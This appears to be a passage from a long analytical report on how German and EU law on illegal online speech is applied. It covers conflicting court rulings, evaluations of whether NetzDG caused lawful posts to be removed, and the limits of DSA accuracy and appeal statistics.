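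*Appeal filed against Berlin court verdict* (Kolter, 2024) describes the first serious split. In May 2024 the Mannheim Regional Court refused to issue a penalty order, holding that a bare geographical phrase is not a slogan because a slogan has to motivate people. The court also noted that the passage in Hamas's 2017 charter differs from the demonstrators' chant and that the Arabic text reads "from its river to its sea". In any case, it would punish the phrase only where the speaker clearly connects it with Hamas's ideology.

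In November 2024 the Berlin Regional Court took the opposite view and fined a woman who had shared the phrase on Instagram. The court relied on a 2008 Federal Court of Justice decision about a Celtic cross that a banned far-right party had used. Under that decision, a symbol belongs to an organisation that has adopted it, even if other people use it innocently. The defence appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

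The main question is whether courts should treat the phrase as a symbol, like a swastika, or as an ambiguous statement. Courts do not ask what someone meant by displaying a swastika, but with an ambiguous statement they must first rule out plausible lawful meanings, such as a demand for equal treatment of Jews and Palestinians. Kolter doubts that a court may skip this step for words that are open to interpretation.

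Several later rulings have followed the Berlin approach. In November 2025 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court held that other people's use of the slogan is irrelevant, according to the case summary *OLG Düsseldorf* (2025). In January 2026 Berlin's highest criminal court quashed an acquittal and ordered a new trial. According to the summary *Kammergericht Berlin* (2026), the lower court had found that the slogan was not a symbol, that its use in an ambiguous context was protected speech, and that there was no criminal intent, whereas the higher court held that Hamas had adopted the English slogan in its 2017 document. In its answer to parliament, the government listed many Arabic uses by Hamas officials but said it knew of no further uses in English or German.

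Bremen's administrative court upheld a ban on the slogan "From the river to the sea" at a rally, but allowed an appeal because it accepted that the case law is contradictory (*Verbot der Parole „From the river to the sea“ auf einer Versammlung*, 2025).

Courts also disagree about § 130. A deacon in Bavaria was accused of spreading conspiracy theories at a memorial service for victims of Nazism, in a way suited to disturbing the public peace. A local court convicted him in January 2024, the regional court acquitted him in August 2025, and the Bavarian Supreme Court quashed the acquittal in April 2026 (Landgericht Deggendorf, *Pressemitteilung 03/26*, 2026).

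Annotators who labelled the slogan lawful based on the Mannheim ruling or unlawful based on the Berlin ruling were not mistaken, so a reference label for such a post needs to specify a court and a date. The police have the same difficulty. In *Careful what you say!*, the legal scholar and journalist Ronen Steinke describes officers at protests in 2025 with a list of punishable phrases, reportedly 22 pages long, and instructions that kept changing with new rulings. By his account, the list treated "Stop the Palestinian Genocide" as legal and "Stop the Palestinian Holocaust" as illegal.

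### Annotators' politics

When a rule leaves room for judgement, annotators' own views can affect how they apply it. In the best-known study of this, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked politically diverse participants in the United States to rate how toxic posts were. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The study concerned offensiveness, so it doesn't show how much politics would sway people applying a statute with written definitions.

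Detailed guidelines should reduce the influence of personal beliefs, and Demus and colleagues wrote theirs with that aim, though they concede that guidelines cannot achieve full objectivity. They also distributed strict and lenient students evenly between the two groups. This balances general strictness, but it would not reveal a student who was strict about attacks on one party and lenient about attacks on another. That risk is real in DeTox because political attitude was the most common ground of discrimination in its hate-speech labels.

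Majority voting can hide such differences, because it discards the minority's answer. Davani and colleagues, whose 2022 work the DeTox team discusses, instead model each annotator separately, so that a system can leave a case undecided when the predicted answers differ. The DeTox team uses majority votes but also publishes each student's labels, so a tester can score a classifier separately on the tweets the students disagreed on. Agreement among three students doesn't prove that the law is clear, since they may share the same politics or misunderstand the offence in the same way.

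## Did Germany's NetzDG cause lawful posts to be removed?

From January 2018, reviewers at the largest social networks had to decide, often within a day, whether posts that users reported violated § 130 or about twenty other criminal provisions. Critics predicted that the companies would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. Several teams later looked for evidence of this, but most never saw the deleted posts.

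### What the law required

NetzDG made large networks act against 22 existing offences, such as defamation and incitement to hatred, as *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains. It created no new speech offences. The law covered commercial networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. They had to check every post reported as unlawful, but did not have to search for unlawful posts themselves. They had 24 hours to delete or block "manifestly unlawful" posts and generally seven days for other unlawful ones. They could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was true, or if they passed the case to a recognised self-regulation body.

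The maximum fine was 5 million euros for a responsible individual and 50 million for a company. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish half-yearly reports on how they handled them.

Germany's parliament passed the NetzDG in June 2017, after voluntary commitments had disappointed the government. According to the federal government's evaluation report (Bundesregierung, 2020), social media companies had promised in 2015 to review most reported posts within 24 hours, and the youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net tested them in 2016 and early 2017 by reporting criminal content as an ordinary user. YouTube removed 90 per cent of it, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent. When jugendschutz.net reported the same content again under its own name, the companies removed nearly all of it.

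Amendments in 2021 gave users a right to have a decision reviewed. In May 2024 Germany repealed most of NetzDG because the DSA now covers the same issues.

The short deadline applied only to posts that were "manifestly" unlawful. According to the law's explanatory memorandum, a post is manifestly unlawful if no in-depth examination is needed to see that it is unlawful. Heldt objects that this leaves open when an examination becomes in-depth. In a survey for the official evaluation, one network said that 95 per cent of the posts reported to it under NetzDG were manifestly unlawful, and another said 8.69 per cent. The networks may have received different kinds of posts, and pornography is easier to recognise than an unlawful attack on someone's reputation. But the size of the gap suggests that the companies also interpreted "manifestly" differently.

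### Why the official figures cover so few removals

Most large networks checked a reported post in two steps. Reviewers first compared it with the company's own rules and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. A reviewer, often from a different team, compared it with the German offences only if it passed the first check. A post that failed the second check was hidden only from users in Germany.

Heldt gives practical reasons for this order. A company can apply one set of rules everywhere, and its own rules are cheaper to apply than criminal law, which requires trained staff and more context. The order also lets a company remove a post after a NetzDG complaint without judging whether the post breaks German law.

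The NetzDG statistics left out many more removals. Facebook counted only complaints made through a special form, which it placed beside its company information rather than next to posts. The form warned users that false statements could be punishable. Users who clicked the ordinary report button next to a post saw only the categories of Facebook's own rules. In the first half of 2018, Facebook counted 886 NetzDG complaints, compared with 264,818 at Twitter and 214,827 at YouTube, which had both built the NetzDG option into their ordinary reporting menus. In July 2019, the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook 2 million euros because it considered the published figures incomplete.

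The statistics also leave out posts that companies found with their own software rather than through a complaint. Among the large networks, only YouTube published how many of the posts reported under NetzDG it had removed for breaking its own rules, so the other networks' figures don't separate those removals from removals of illegal posts.

NetzDG could still have caused some of these uncounted removals. Suppose Facebook, worried about fines, widened its definition of hate speech or told reviewers to enforce it more strictly. If a user then reported a harsh but lawful post with the ordinary button, and Facebook deleted it because of this change, the law would have caused the removal, but the NetzDG report wouldn't count it. Heldt notes that the wording of the companies' rules is very similar to that of the law, though this doesn't establish which influenced the other.

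### What the rejected complaints show

The companies rejected most NetzDG complaints. The Bundesregierung compiled the figures from their reports, counting each reported post as one complaint.

| Half-year | Twitter: complaints | Acted on | YouTube: complaints | Acted on | Facebook: complaints | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 264,818 | 11% | 214,827 | 27% | 1,704 | 21% |
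| Second half of 2018 | 256,462 | 9% | 250,957 | 22% | 1,048 | 35% |
| First half of 2019 | 503,464 | 9% | 304,425 | 23% | 1,050 | 33% |
| Second half of 2019 | 843,527 | 16% | 277,478 | 26% | 4,274 | 24% |

These figures show that companies did not delete everything that was reported, contrary to the crudest prediction. They provide very little evidence about whether the companies deleted the right posts, because nobody knows how many complaints were justified.

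Twitter acted on 28,645 complaints in the first half of 2018, 11 per cent of those it received. If only 5 per cent of the reported posts were unlawful (about 13,200), at least 15,400 of Twitter's removals, more than half, were of lawful posts. If 20 per cent were unlawful, Twitter left at least 24,300 unlawful posts online. The acceptance rate is consistent with either figure. The 5 per cent figure is quite possible, given how often prosecutors clear posts that lay readers consider criminal.

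Heldt thinks the fear of over-removal "doesn't seem to have materialised" in the takedown numbers. But she also shows that the companies collected these numbers in different ways and concludes that they are no basis for evaluating the law, which is reason to be careful with her inference.

The reports suggest that the companies rarely examined posts at length. In the second half of 2019, about 88 per cent of removals came within 24 hours. Twitter recorded 2,502 cases that depended on disputed facts, but asked the person who had posted for a comment in only 137. No network consulted outside experts on more than a few dozen complaints in any half-year. A quick decision can be correct, and many threats or Holocaust denials need no expert, but the companies seldom used the extra time the law allowed for hard cases.

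The self-regulation body meant to take such cases gained recognition only in January 2020. By June it had published three decisions, and in two of them it found the post lawful.

### The official reviews and an independent one

The Justice Ministry commissioned a legal evaluation from a team at Humboldt University in Berlin. In *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz in der Bewährung*, Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020) define over-removal as deleting lawful content and under-removal as failing to delete unlawful content. They looked for structural errors of either kind rather than isolated mistakes. They state that a clear answer would require a comprehensive check of the posts, and that they had no decisions to check.

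They examined the incentives instead. They argue that a wrongly kept post stays visible and can embarrass the company, while the public learns of a wrongful deletion only if the user who posted it complains publicly. This gives companies a slight reason to delete, with or without NetzDG. In their view, the law added no further incentive, because it punished companies for failing to run a proper complaints procedure, and systematically deleting lawful posts would also be such a failure.

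They acknowledge that this reading of the law is disputable. The ministry's guidelines on fines discussed only failures to delete, though they did not exclude fines for deleting too much. A cautious company lawyer would probably have prepared for fines for deleting too little.

Under the guidelines, a company would not be at fault over a post whose legality remained doubtful after reasonable effort, for example because lower courts had contradicted each other or because the post was satire on the edge of the law. By the end of June 2020 the Federal Office of Justice had opened 1,462 proceedings and issued one fine, the one over Facebook's report. However, 1,353 of the proceedings had begun with a user complaining that a network had failed to delete a post. Companies therefore faced little risk in practice for keeping an unlawful post, but nearly all the pressure that did reach them was to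 delete posts.

Eifert and colleagues also asked lawyers, associations and campaign groups about their experience. Hardly anyone reported systematic over-removal, and experts at a workshop in November 2019 agreed that the early fears had not come true. The evaluation concludes that, without a full review of content, the claim that NetzDG causes systematic over-removal remains "mere speculation", and that the lack of reports from the people affected makes it implausible.

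This last step is the weakest. A lack of reported cases is good evidence against over-removal only if wrongful deletions usually come to light, and Eifert and colleagues had just explained why they usually don't. A user whose comment is removed under a platform rule has no particular reason to blame NetzDG or to tell a campaign group about it. The evaluation does support the narrower conclusion that nobody had documented systematic over-removal through the NetzDG complaints procedure.

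The German federal government similarly found no signs of over-removal in its own report, mainly because the networks had removed only about 20 per cent of reported posts on average. It knew of court cases about deleted posts and blocked accounts, but as far as it could tell, these all arose from the companies' own rules. It argued that removing a lawful post for breaking those rules is not automatically over-removal, since a network may restrict more than the criminal law does. The government conceded in the same report that the available data were not enough to judge the quality of the companies' decisions.

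In 2021, a team led by Marc Liesching, a professor of media law in Leipzig, published a third evaluation, which no public or private body had commissioned. In *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, Liesching, Funke and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies, the monitoring reports and the transparency reports of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. They then developed criteria for recognising over-removal, applied them to this material and concluded that the evidence pointed towards it. The FDP-Fraktion (2021), the parliamentary group of Germany's liberal party, then in opposition, contrasted the study with the two official findings and stressed that those had lacked such criteria.

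Explicit criteria are an improvement because they let readers see what would count as evidence. But Liesching's team applied theirs to existing statistics and descriptions of procedures, without a representative sample of deleted posts. The team could therefore identify signs of a problem, but could not measure how many lawful posts it affected.

Much of the disagreement is about whether deletions under the companies' own rules count as an effect of NetzDG. Eifert and colleagues considered it quite plausible that the threat of fines led networks to delete more under those rules, but said that their material could not settle the question. If these deletions count, the official reviews left out most of what the effect would be. If they don't, a company can keep its over-removal from being counted by writing broader rules, much as a British platform can under the Bypass Strategy. The user loses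 the same lawful post either way. A better test of what the law caused is whether the company would have deleted the post without NetzDG, whichever rule it cited.

### An audit of 1,600 posts

Going beyond company statistics required reading the posts themselves. For *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* (2024), Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues persuaded a medium-sized German platform to share everything its users had posted from January to April 2019, including the posts that moderators had deleted. The data contained 2,887,228 posts, about 24,000 a day, and the moderators' stated reasons for each deletion.

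The team drew two random samples of 800, one from all posts and one from deleted posts only. Two advanced law students read every post independently and checked it against a long list of German and international legal provisions and against rules from Facebook and a smaller platform. They could see the surrounding conversation where it was available. They didn't know what the moderators had decided, or that one sample consisted entirely of deletions. Three senior colleagues, one of them a law professor, helped them settle their disagreements.

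For criminal offences, the readers applied the standard German prosecutors use to decide whether to bring charges, which is that a conviction is more likely than an acquittal. This corresponds to a removal threshold of 0.5.

In the sample of all posts, the moderators had deleted 83 of 800 (10.4 per cent), which is typical of online discussion forums. They gave a legal reason for only three of these deletions, and the researchers considered all three posts lawful, including one about being scared of becoming gay. The researchers considered seven other posts in the sample unlawful. The moderators had left five of these online and deleted two without giving a legal reason.

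The sample of deleted posts gives a better view of the legal decisions, because it contains more of them.

| | Researchers: unlawful | Researchers: lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators deleted for legal reasons | 3 | 26 | 29 |
| Moderators deleted for other reasons | 28 | 743 | 771 |
| Total | 31 | 769 | 800 |

The researchers agreed with 3 of the 29 deletions made on legal grounds, a precision of about 10 per cent. The moderators recognised only 3 of the 31 unlawful posts in the sample as illegal, though they deleted the other 28 anyway. Moderators and researchers gave the same answer on 93 per cent of the posts, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.06 because so few posts were illegal.

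Of the 26 lawful posts that the moderators had called illegal, the researchers thought 5 might have broken the platform's rules. They found no ground in law or in the rules for deleting the other 21, which included advice on which black high-cut shoes to buy, a recommendation to follow one's dreams honestly, and a question about a good computer.

The audit documents over-removal, but the usual explanation, one-sided penalties, doesn't account for errors like these. A platform that fears fines may delete a post with a 10 or 30 per cent chance of being unlawful, but there is practically no chance that a court would convict somebody for shoe advice. Moderators may instead have clicked the wrong reason, removed off-topic posts, or deleted a whole thread because of one bad comment.

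Most of the deletions didn't involve the law. The researchers could justify only 166 of the 800 under any provision or rule on their list. The rest carried labels such as "troll" or "provocation", and some were ordinary political comments. One compared leaving the EU in protest at British politics with smashing one's own computer screen because of hunger in Africa. Since the list used rules borrowed from Facebook and another platform, some of these deletions may have followed local customs that the researchers didn't know. But they suspect that the moderators had wide discretion and used it.

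Moderators also missed unlawful posts. The samples suggest that, on an average day, the platform deleted about 81 lawful posts as illegal and left about 150 unlawful ones online. The ranges for these estimates are wide, from 62 to 102 for lawful posts deleted and from 60 to 229 for unlawful posts missed, and the confidence level is only 80 per cent. The estimate for missed posts is based on five that the researchers found in the samples.

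Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on judgement. The two students agreed on whether a post was unlawful for 92.5 per cent of the deleted posts and 97 per cent of the general sample. These figures are high partly because unlawful posts were rare. The students named the same legal provision for only one of the seven unlawful posts in the general sample, a long attack on Islam that they considered unlawful abuse of a religion. Some of these posts took up to 43 minutes to assess, whereas moderators at Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, had about 30 seconds for each item.

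The audit has three limits as evidence about NetzDG. The platform is unnamed, so readers can't tell whether it had the two million users that brought a network under the law. The researchers also defined illegality much more broadly than NetzDG's list. They included unfair competition, for example, and the three legal deletions they agreed with all concerned illegal drugs, which the list doesn't cover. All the data come from 2019, when the law was already in force, so they can't show whether moderators behaved differently before it.

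The moderators were also human, a mix of paid staff and community volunteers. The audit gives no error rate for any classifier. But a classifier trained on this platform's records would learn the moderators' mistakes, since about nine in ten of the posts they marked as illegal were lawful.

### Deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* is a much-quoted 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University in the United States. Its researchers collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels, checked later which had disappeared, and had lawyers assess those. In Germany, 99.7 per cent of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9 per cent of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful.

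The result is similar to the medium-sized platform's, where 96 per cent of the deleted posts were lawful. Both figures cover all deletions, including spam, insults that fall short of a crime, and off-topic comments. They show that very few of the comments deleted from German discussion pages are criminal, but not that platforms mistook 99 per cent of these comments for crimes.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether a comment was deleted by Facebook or YouTube, by the newspaper or politician who runs the page, or by the person who wrote it. NetzDG put pressure only on the platforms, but the headline figure would be the same even if users had deleted half of the comments themselves.

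Comparison with other countries doesn't help much either. The report's figure for Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG, is 94.6 per cent on both platforms. The German figures are a few percentage points higher, but that gap could reflect differences in what each country punishes, which pages the researchers chose, or how often users write something criminal.

The lawful share of deleted comments also leaves out the comments that stayed online. Suppose users write 100,000 lawful comments and 100 unlawful ones, and moderators delete 1,000 lawful comments and 10 unlawful ones. About 99 per cent of the deleted comments are lawful, but the moderators have removed only 1 per cent of all lawful comments and missed 90 per cent of the unlawful ones. Researchers need the false positive rate, which is 1 per cent in this example, to judge the burden on lawful speakers.

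### Unlawful posts that stayed online

Tests using unlawful content suggest that the same companies removed too little. In early 2020 the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist groups, reported videos to YouTube that it considered clearly illegal under NetzDG. YouTube blocked 35 per cent of them.

This looks like a decline from the 90 per cent that jugendschutz.net recorded before the law, but the two organisations chose their own examples, and nobody has shown that these were equally clear. The earlier test found that companies treated a known organisation's complaints differently from an ordinary user's, so results may depend as much on who complains as on the content. In the 2020 test, YouTube left up most of the videos that specialists considered clear violations, which makes it hard to believe that fear of fines had led it to delete everything doubtful.

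Missed illegal videos are no evidence against over-removal, however. The medium-sized platform made both kinds of mistake in the same four months.

### What happened to online hate

Two studies used difference-in-differences to estimate the law's effect on the tone of discussion. This method compares how an outcome changes in a group the law affects with how it changes in a group the law affects less or not at all. If both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, the difference between the two changes is the law's effect.

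Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared tweets by German users close to the political right with tweets by similar users in Austria, which shares a language with Germany but had no such law at the time. After NetzDG took effect, hateful language in German tweets about migration became less intense and less frequent relative to the Austrian ones. They found no comparable change in tweets on other subjects.

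Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) also studied offline behaviour in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*. They found that posts became less hateful and that posts about refugees became less inflammatory. Hate crimes against refugees fell more in German towns where more people used far-right social media, by about 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation of use. Attitudes to refugees hardly changed, and the researchers attribute the decline in hate crimes to attackers finding it harder to coordinate online.

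These are the best available estimates of any effect of NetzDG, and they are evidence against the view that the law changed nothing because companies applied their own rules first. If the law reduced hate on the platforms, it changed what companies removed, what users were willing to write, or both.

Both studies measured how hateful or toxic the language was, and most hateful posts in German datasets are lawful, so the studies don't show that the reduction fell on unlawful posts. Hateful language could have dropped because platforms deleted incitement, because they deleted harsh but lawful criticism of migration policy, or because users softened their wording to avoid trouble. A supporter of the law might welcome all three, but deleting lawful criticism is over-removal, and the softer wording may also be a harm if people held back lawful opinions.

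If removing posts prevents attacks on refugees, some wrongful removals may be justified. But an estimate of that benefit doesn't measure the number of wrongful removals.

### What a causal answer would need

Researchers would have to compare how often a platform removed lawful posts before and after the law. They could take random samples of German posts from 2017 and 2018, including posts that later disappeared, and ask trained lawyers to judge whether each was lawful, without telling them which ones the platform had removed. They would then calculate what share of the lawful posts the platform had removed in each year.

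Most lawful posts are about everyday topics and carry no legal risk, so including them would make any effect harder to detect. The samples would need many posts close to the legal line, where a threat of fines should matter most. Because these posts are hard to judge, the lawyers would also have to record how confident they were. An apparent wrongful removal is weaker evidence of over-removal if half of the lawyers would have convicted the poster.

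A simple comparison of the two years would still mix up the law with everything else that changed, such as new detection software or a change in the news. Austrian posts could serve as the comparison again:

effect of NetzDG = (German rate after − German rate before) − (Austrian rate after − Austrian rate before)

Suppose platforms removed 6 per cent of lawful borderline posts in Germany in 2017 and 10 per cent in 2018, while the Austrian rate rose from 5 to 7 per cent. The German rate rose by 4 percentage points and the Austrian rate by 2, so the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 2 percentage points.

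Even this comparison is doubtful, because posts that companies deleted under their own rules disappeared in Austria too. If NetzDG led a company to tighten its worldwide rules, the Austrian rate would rise along with the German one, and the calculation would subtract part of the law's effect. If one of Austria's two points came from the German law, the true effect in Germany would be 3 points. Andres and Slivko's estimate may be too low for the same reason.

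The year 2017 isn't a clean baseline either, because the companies had been promising faster deletion under threat of legislation since 2015. Researchers could include earlier years, but they would need the posts deleted then. NetzDG required companies to keep removed content for only ten weeks, as evidence for prosecutors, and didn't cover content deleted before the law took effect. Unless a company or a researcher kept copies of those earlier deletions, researchers can't obtain the posts they need for the "before" half of the comparison, even with a later right of access.

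## What has been measured under later laws?

The DSA, which replaced most of NetzDG in May 2024, requires platforms to publish far more about their decisions than NetzDG did, including accuracy figures for automated tools. Other laws passed since 2018 set shorter deadlines or harsher penalties but produce hardly any evidence about mistakes.

| Law | What it covers | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Data on errors |
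|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA (EU) | Anything unlawful under EU or national law | None fixed | 6% of worldwide turnover | Platforms' own accuracy figures; reversals on appeal |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Content that a provider has "reasonable grounds to infer" is criminal | "Swiftly", once the provider is aware of it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | No official rate of wrongful removal |
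| Terrorist content regulation (EU) | Incitement, including by glorification; recruitment; instructions; threats | One hour after an official order | 4% of worldwide turnover, for persistent failure | Counts of removals, complaints and reinstatements |
| Avia law (France) | "Manifestly" unlawful hate speech and some other offences | 24 hours | Fine of 250,000 euros, more for companies | None, because the duty never took effect |
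| FOSTA (US) | Running a website with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution | None | 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases | None |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | 48 hours after a valid request | Civil penalties | No duty to report any |

The deadline matters as well as the wording and the penalty, because a short deadline gives platforms less time to investigate doubtful posts.

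### Statements of reasons under the DSA

The DSA lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. When a platform restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains that these statements also go automatically into a public database run by the European Commission. The database has existed since September 2023, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). In the second half of 2025, the eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these records with the platforms' own half-yearly reports for the same period.

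The database contains details about each decision, such as its ground and whether software made it, but not the post itself, so nobody can use it to check whether a decision was right. It also contains little about the law. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that they record a post as breaking their own terms even when it also breaks the law. Only Snapchat systematically marked such overlaps, doing so for 28.9 per cent of its removals under its terms. As with NetzDG, the official category of illegal content leaves out most of the illegal content that platforms remove.

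Platforms' own reports often disagree with the statements they submit to the database, even on basic counts. For actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, YouTube reported 29.95 million on user content but submitted only 0.17 million matching statements. TikTok reported 259 million and submitted 169 million. For actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, Snapchat reported 2,961 but submitted 1.76 million statements. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X labelled practically all of its statements as free of automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had acted on the day the content appeared. A researcher who wanted to know what share of a company's removals involved a classifier would therefore get different answers from its report and its database statements.

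### The accuracy of "accuracy"

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that "accuracy" is itself open to interpretation. Literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and the law does not specify which posts to test or whose judgement counts as correct.

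Harmonised templates, in force since July 2025, now ask for accuracy, precision and recall. This is an improvement, because the three figures together reveal something about the posts a platform used for testing. If b is the share of test items that broke the rules, the missed violations make up b × (1 − recall) of the test set, and the wrongly flagged items make up b × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together these are all the errors, or 1 − accuracy, so

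b = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first three columns below are the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the reports. The last applies the formula to them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most 2% |
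| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

Facebook could report perfect accuracy while missing nearly half of all violations because violations were so rare in its test. TikTok's figures suggest that almost every item in its test set broke the rules. A program that flagged everything in such a set would have a precision of about 96 per cent, and TikTok's was 97.6 per cent. Facebook's precision was similar, but it came from a very different test.

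Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one set of items, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.89. YouTube's recall would mean that its systems missed 998 of every 1,000 violations, and a program that flagged nothing would match YouTube's accuracy. YouTube may define recall in its own way, particularly since it reported 0.9996 for advertisements. The calculation also fails if a platform averaged its figures over several tools or languages, but then the published numbers don't describe any single test.

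Small error rates still affect many people. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automatically and without human review. If the earlier precision of 97.6 per cent applied to the automated removals, about 2.3 million of them were wrong by TikTok's own standard. The number could be much higher if the test videos were easier to judge than the ones the system removes in practice.

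All these figures measure compliance with platform rules rather than the law, so a platform could raise its precision by adopting a cruder rule, as under the Bypass Strategy.

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, thinks the problem began with the drafting. He distinguishes operational metrics, such as the number of removals, from evaluation metrics, which require a person to judge whether decisions were right. During its 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which metrics they already published, and the final list in the law looks much like those metrics. The accuracy duty is the only evaluation metric on the list, and Davy calls the information platforms have supplied under it "essentially meaningless".

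Companies could publish better measures of accuracy. In 2019 an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these figures, though it already used the figures internally. The objection has some merit, because trained readers often disagree about hate speech, but a company could address it by also publishing how often its reviewers disagree.

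### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The DSA lets users complain to the platform free of charge, and platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions users appealed in the law's first two years. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, using the largest platforms' reports, that they reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39.1 per cent) in the second half of 2025. He calls this rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate.

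That description is too generous, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal. If e is the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wronged users who appeal, and r the share of other users who appeal, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will produce

overturn rate = (e × w) / [(e × w) + (1 − e) × r]

Two invented platforms show how little this reveals about e.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
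|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 (5%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wronged users who appeal | 20% | 5% |
| Other users who appeal | 2% | 2.4% |
| Successful appeals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed appeals | 19,000 | 19,200 |
| Overturn rate | 34% | 34% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but its users have mostly given up complaining, like the creators in the Tilburg experiment.

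Reversal rates range from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the online retailer SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2 per cent. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, attract more hopeless appeals, or review its decisions less generously. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same half-year, which could discourage some users with good cases.

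Changes within one company are more informative. In late 2024 Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Davy notes that the number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, unless Meta's reviewers had become more lenient or its users had become better at choosing what to appeal. It does not show how large the increase was.

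### The out-of-court bodies

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, much as in the second version of the Tilburg experiment. The published overturn rates are high, but they include many decisions that went against the platform only because it never supplied the post.

| Source and period | Against the platform, all decisions | Against the platform, after review |
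|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 88% of 10,285 | 59% of 2,907 |
| User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| All very large platforms' reports, second half of 2025 | 85.5% of 7,770 | Not separated |

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) clearly separates the two kinds of decision and lists 7,378 default decisions for users, most of them about suspended accounts. The earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) says the Centre overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions, but about two-thirds of those overturns were also defaults, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The figures for the Berlin body User Rights come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services, so all of them have an interest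 in showing that outside review is worthwhile.

The Appeals Centre's reviewers decide whether a platform followed its own policies. They don't apply criminal law, and they reject disputes about illegality as outside their remit. In one case, Facebook clearly misapplied Meta's nudity rules when it removed a photographer's nude picture, because he had blurred the nipples as the rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults, and Meta did so.

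Where it reviewed the content, the centre overturned 52 per cent of removals and 63 per cent of decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it disagreed with 35 of 77 removals (45 per cent) and with 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post online (70 per cent). Different people bring the two kinds of case, so these rates do not show whether platforms more often remove too little hate speech or too much. Three campaigning organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left online, and they have good reason to choose clear violations. An individual whose post was removed may complain simply because he is angry.

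These bodies, whose decisions are not binding, put less pressure on platforms than the one in the laboratory did. User Rights reports that cases at TikTok ended in line with its recommendation nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. The bodies also hear few cases. Users submitted 14,989 out-of-court disputes about the very large platforms in the second half of 2025, or roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

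### "Reasonable grounds to infer" in the UK

Section 192 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a provider to treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal, not to predict a conviction. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024), the provider must have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed.

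Missing information therefore has opposite effects in the two parts of the test. The post stays up if nothing indicates what the speaker intended, because the provider lacks grounds to infer the offence. But when there is no sign of a defence, the second part is met and the post is removed. If a historian uploaded pages from a terrorist manual for research, a court would hear about the research, but a classifier that processes only the pages would detect the incriminating text without the facts that excuse it.

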